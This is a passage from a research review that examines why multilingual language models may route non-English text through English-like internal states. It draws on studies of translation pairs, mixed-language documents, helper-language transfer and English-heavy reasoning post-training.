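Leino and Tiedemann ran the best-controlled test of translation pairs. They trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each. The text was always 80% English and 20% Finnish, and translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of it. The effect of translation is harder to isolate in *OpenSeal*, because its parallel-only version also had about twice the English share of the other version.

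English and Finnish states became equally well aligned in all four models, with a peak correlation of about 0.7. But this measure isn't affected by linear changes of coordinates, so it would give the same score wherever the shared states lay in relation to English words. It therefore can't detect an anchor. Applying the logit lens to Finnish text in these four models would test for one directly. If translation pairs strengthen the English anchor, the English lead should grow from the 0% model to the 5% one.

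Translations in the training data may also help a model move away from English. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* compares models trained on equal amounts of English and one other European language, with and without the documents that contained both. When translating from English, the English–German model produced German only 44% of the time without those documents, compared with 87% with them, and mostly repeated the English in the remaining cases. Restoring only the translated documents raised the figure to 90%.

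The researchers also checked how often a word or sentence was closest to its own translation at layer 12 of 24.

| Training text | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 69% | 94% |
| No mixed-language documents | 55% | 93% |

Bilingual documents thus mattered much more for matching words than for matching sentences. Most lens studies use single words, so their results may depend on bilingual text more than results from whole sentences would.

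### English inside text in other languages

English also appears in documents that count as another language. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half the documents in a Chinese web corpus mix Chinese and English, compared with only 0.4% of those in an English one.

The extra English tokens probably change the languages' shares very little. Even if English made up a tenth of every mixed document, it would be only about 5% of the Chinese corpus. But the imbalance could still matter because, in the training update described earlier, a token's output row moves towards the hidden state just before it. When "Microsoft" appears in a Chinese sentence, its row moves towards a state from Chinese text. The rows for Chinese words rarely move towards states from English text.

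English rows might therefore end up close to states from both languages, even when the languages have equal shares of the text. This explanation is speculative, and it applies less well to ordinary words such as "flower", because much of the English in Chinese documents is names and technical terms.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the effect of mixed text in models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. In one version, they replaced every mixed document with an unmixed one. In a control, they replaced the same number of unmixed documents instead. They scored alignment as the fraction of sentences that were more similar to their own translation than to any other sentence.

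| Training text | Chinese perplexity | Alignment with English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2 | 0.66 |
| Control | 40.5 | 0.66 |
| No mixed documents | 66.0 | 0.43 |

Part of the drop may come from a change in topics, since Chinese documents with no English probably contain less about technology and foreign companies.

Sentence alignment fell sharply here but hardly changed in the experiments with European languages. One likely reason is that those languages had as much text as English and shared its script, while Chinese had only a hundredth as much text and a different script. Mixed text may matter most for languages with little training text and their own script, such as Chinese in Llama-2.

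*Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (Rooryck, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. The researchers trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese, and used a language model to insert words and sentences from one language into text in another. Mixing the languages this way brought translations closer together, particularly across scripts, and the effect lasted when training moved on to single-language documents.

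Neither study measured which language's words were closest to the aligned states. Mixed text could strengthen the English anchor or draw English and Chinese towards a point between them.

### Variety, quality and similarity to other languages

English text might also be unusually useful for learning other languages because of its variety and quality. In the comparison by Foroutan and colleagues, English helped Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages about as much as Russian did at allocations up to 50%, and slightly less at 60% and above.

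Foroutan and colleagues think the smaller languages could still rely on their own text at lower allocations. A closely related helper language became more valuable when they had very little text of their own.

These results cover loss (prediction error), not latent language. But the models trained with equal amounts of English and Russian as helpers would be especially useful for a lens test. If Ukrainian text passed through English in those models, neither a larger share of the training data nor a closer similarity to Ukrainian could easily explain it.

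Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, compared many more helper languages, also at equal shares. They took the loss that a model trained on one language reached after *d* tokens, and found the number of tokens *T* that a model needed to reach the same loss when half its text was in a helper language:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2d - T}{d}$$

The mixed model spends only half its training on the target language, so a score of zero means the helper made no difference. If *d* is 42 billion tokens, a helper that reduces *T* from 84 billion to 75.6 billion scores 0.2.

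Longpre and colleagues found that English was among the five best helpers for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. The amount of text can't explain English's position, because the helper language always made up half of it. But English was only a little ahead of French, and the researchers measured only 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. Like Foroutan and colleagues, they measured loss.

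A shared script helped too. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs. English may benefit from this because many languages on the web use the Latin alphabet.

In the distance calculation for many languages, French (10% of the text) came out slightly ahead of English (25%), by 0.28 to 0.25, because it resembled three other Romance languages with 10% each. That example treated English as unrelated to all four. If English has a dot product of *d* with each Romance language, the two scores become

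$$\text{English: } 0.25 + 0.4d, \qquad \text{French: } 0.28 + 0.25d.$$

English leads once *d* is above 0.2. English could therefore become the anchor because it moderately resembles several large languages, even where a family of closely related languages has more text.

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, found some evidence of this resemblance in Llama-3-8B. They plotted the model's hidden states for the same 1,000 sentences in five languages. The Dutch and Italian states were near the English ones even in the first and last layers, while the Japanese and Korean states remained partly separate from the others in the middle layers.

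The plots don't show that English is at the centre, because closeness between two languages, such as Dutch and English, is mutual. Tezuka and Inoue assumed an English-centred space and defined the shared point for each language as the average of its own states and the English ones. Their later experiments, which switched off neurons that moved states towards this point, therefore can't test whether English is the anchor.

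### English-heavy training after pretraining

Models also read a lot of English after pretraining, because developers often use mostly English examples to train them to follow instructions and reason. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* that this kind of training shapes how models reason in other languages.

The researchers studied three models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5 models to imitate its reasoning model R1. The models solved school mathematics problems in 11 languages and wrote out their reasoning in the language of the problem. The researchers cut off this reasoning at different points and asked for the answer immediately. The models often answered correctly before the answer had appeared in their written reasoning, especially in languages with plenty of training data. This early success largely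 disappeared on competition problems.

The researchers then used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer through the layers, and the curves were very similar in all 11 languages. This suggests a common process, but it can't show that the process uses English, because the answers were numbers and looked the same in every language.

Liu and colleagues compared hidden states across languages and found evidence of what they call an English-centred pathway. States for well-resourced languages, including Chinese and Russian, were closer to the English states than those for Japanese or Telugu were. States for German stayed close to the English ones even when the model answered wrongly, while states for Thai were closer when it answered correctly than when it didn't.

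Liu and colleagues compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages. That average includes Swahili and Telugu, so German could look especially close to English only because well-resourced languages resemble one another. Repeating the comparison with Chinese or Spanish in place of English would show whether English is special. Liu and colleagues also note that related languages may look similar because of factors other than reasoning.

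They link the weaker alignment of languages such as Swahili to a smaller influence from English-centred post-training. But they compared hidden states only in the R1-trained models, not in the Qwen2.5 models before that training, so they couldn't measure what the training changed.

Other evidence suggests that the default starts earlier. Qian and Scherrer found it in base models, before any instruction tuning, and Bayazit and colleagues saw no systematic shift towards English after it. Long training on English reasoning could still strengthen an existing default. Researchers could test this by patching the Qwen2.5 models on the same non-English problems before and after training on R1's outputs.
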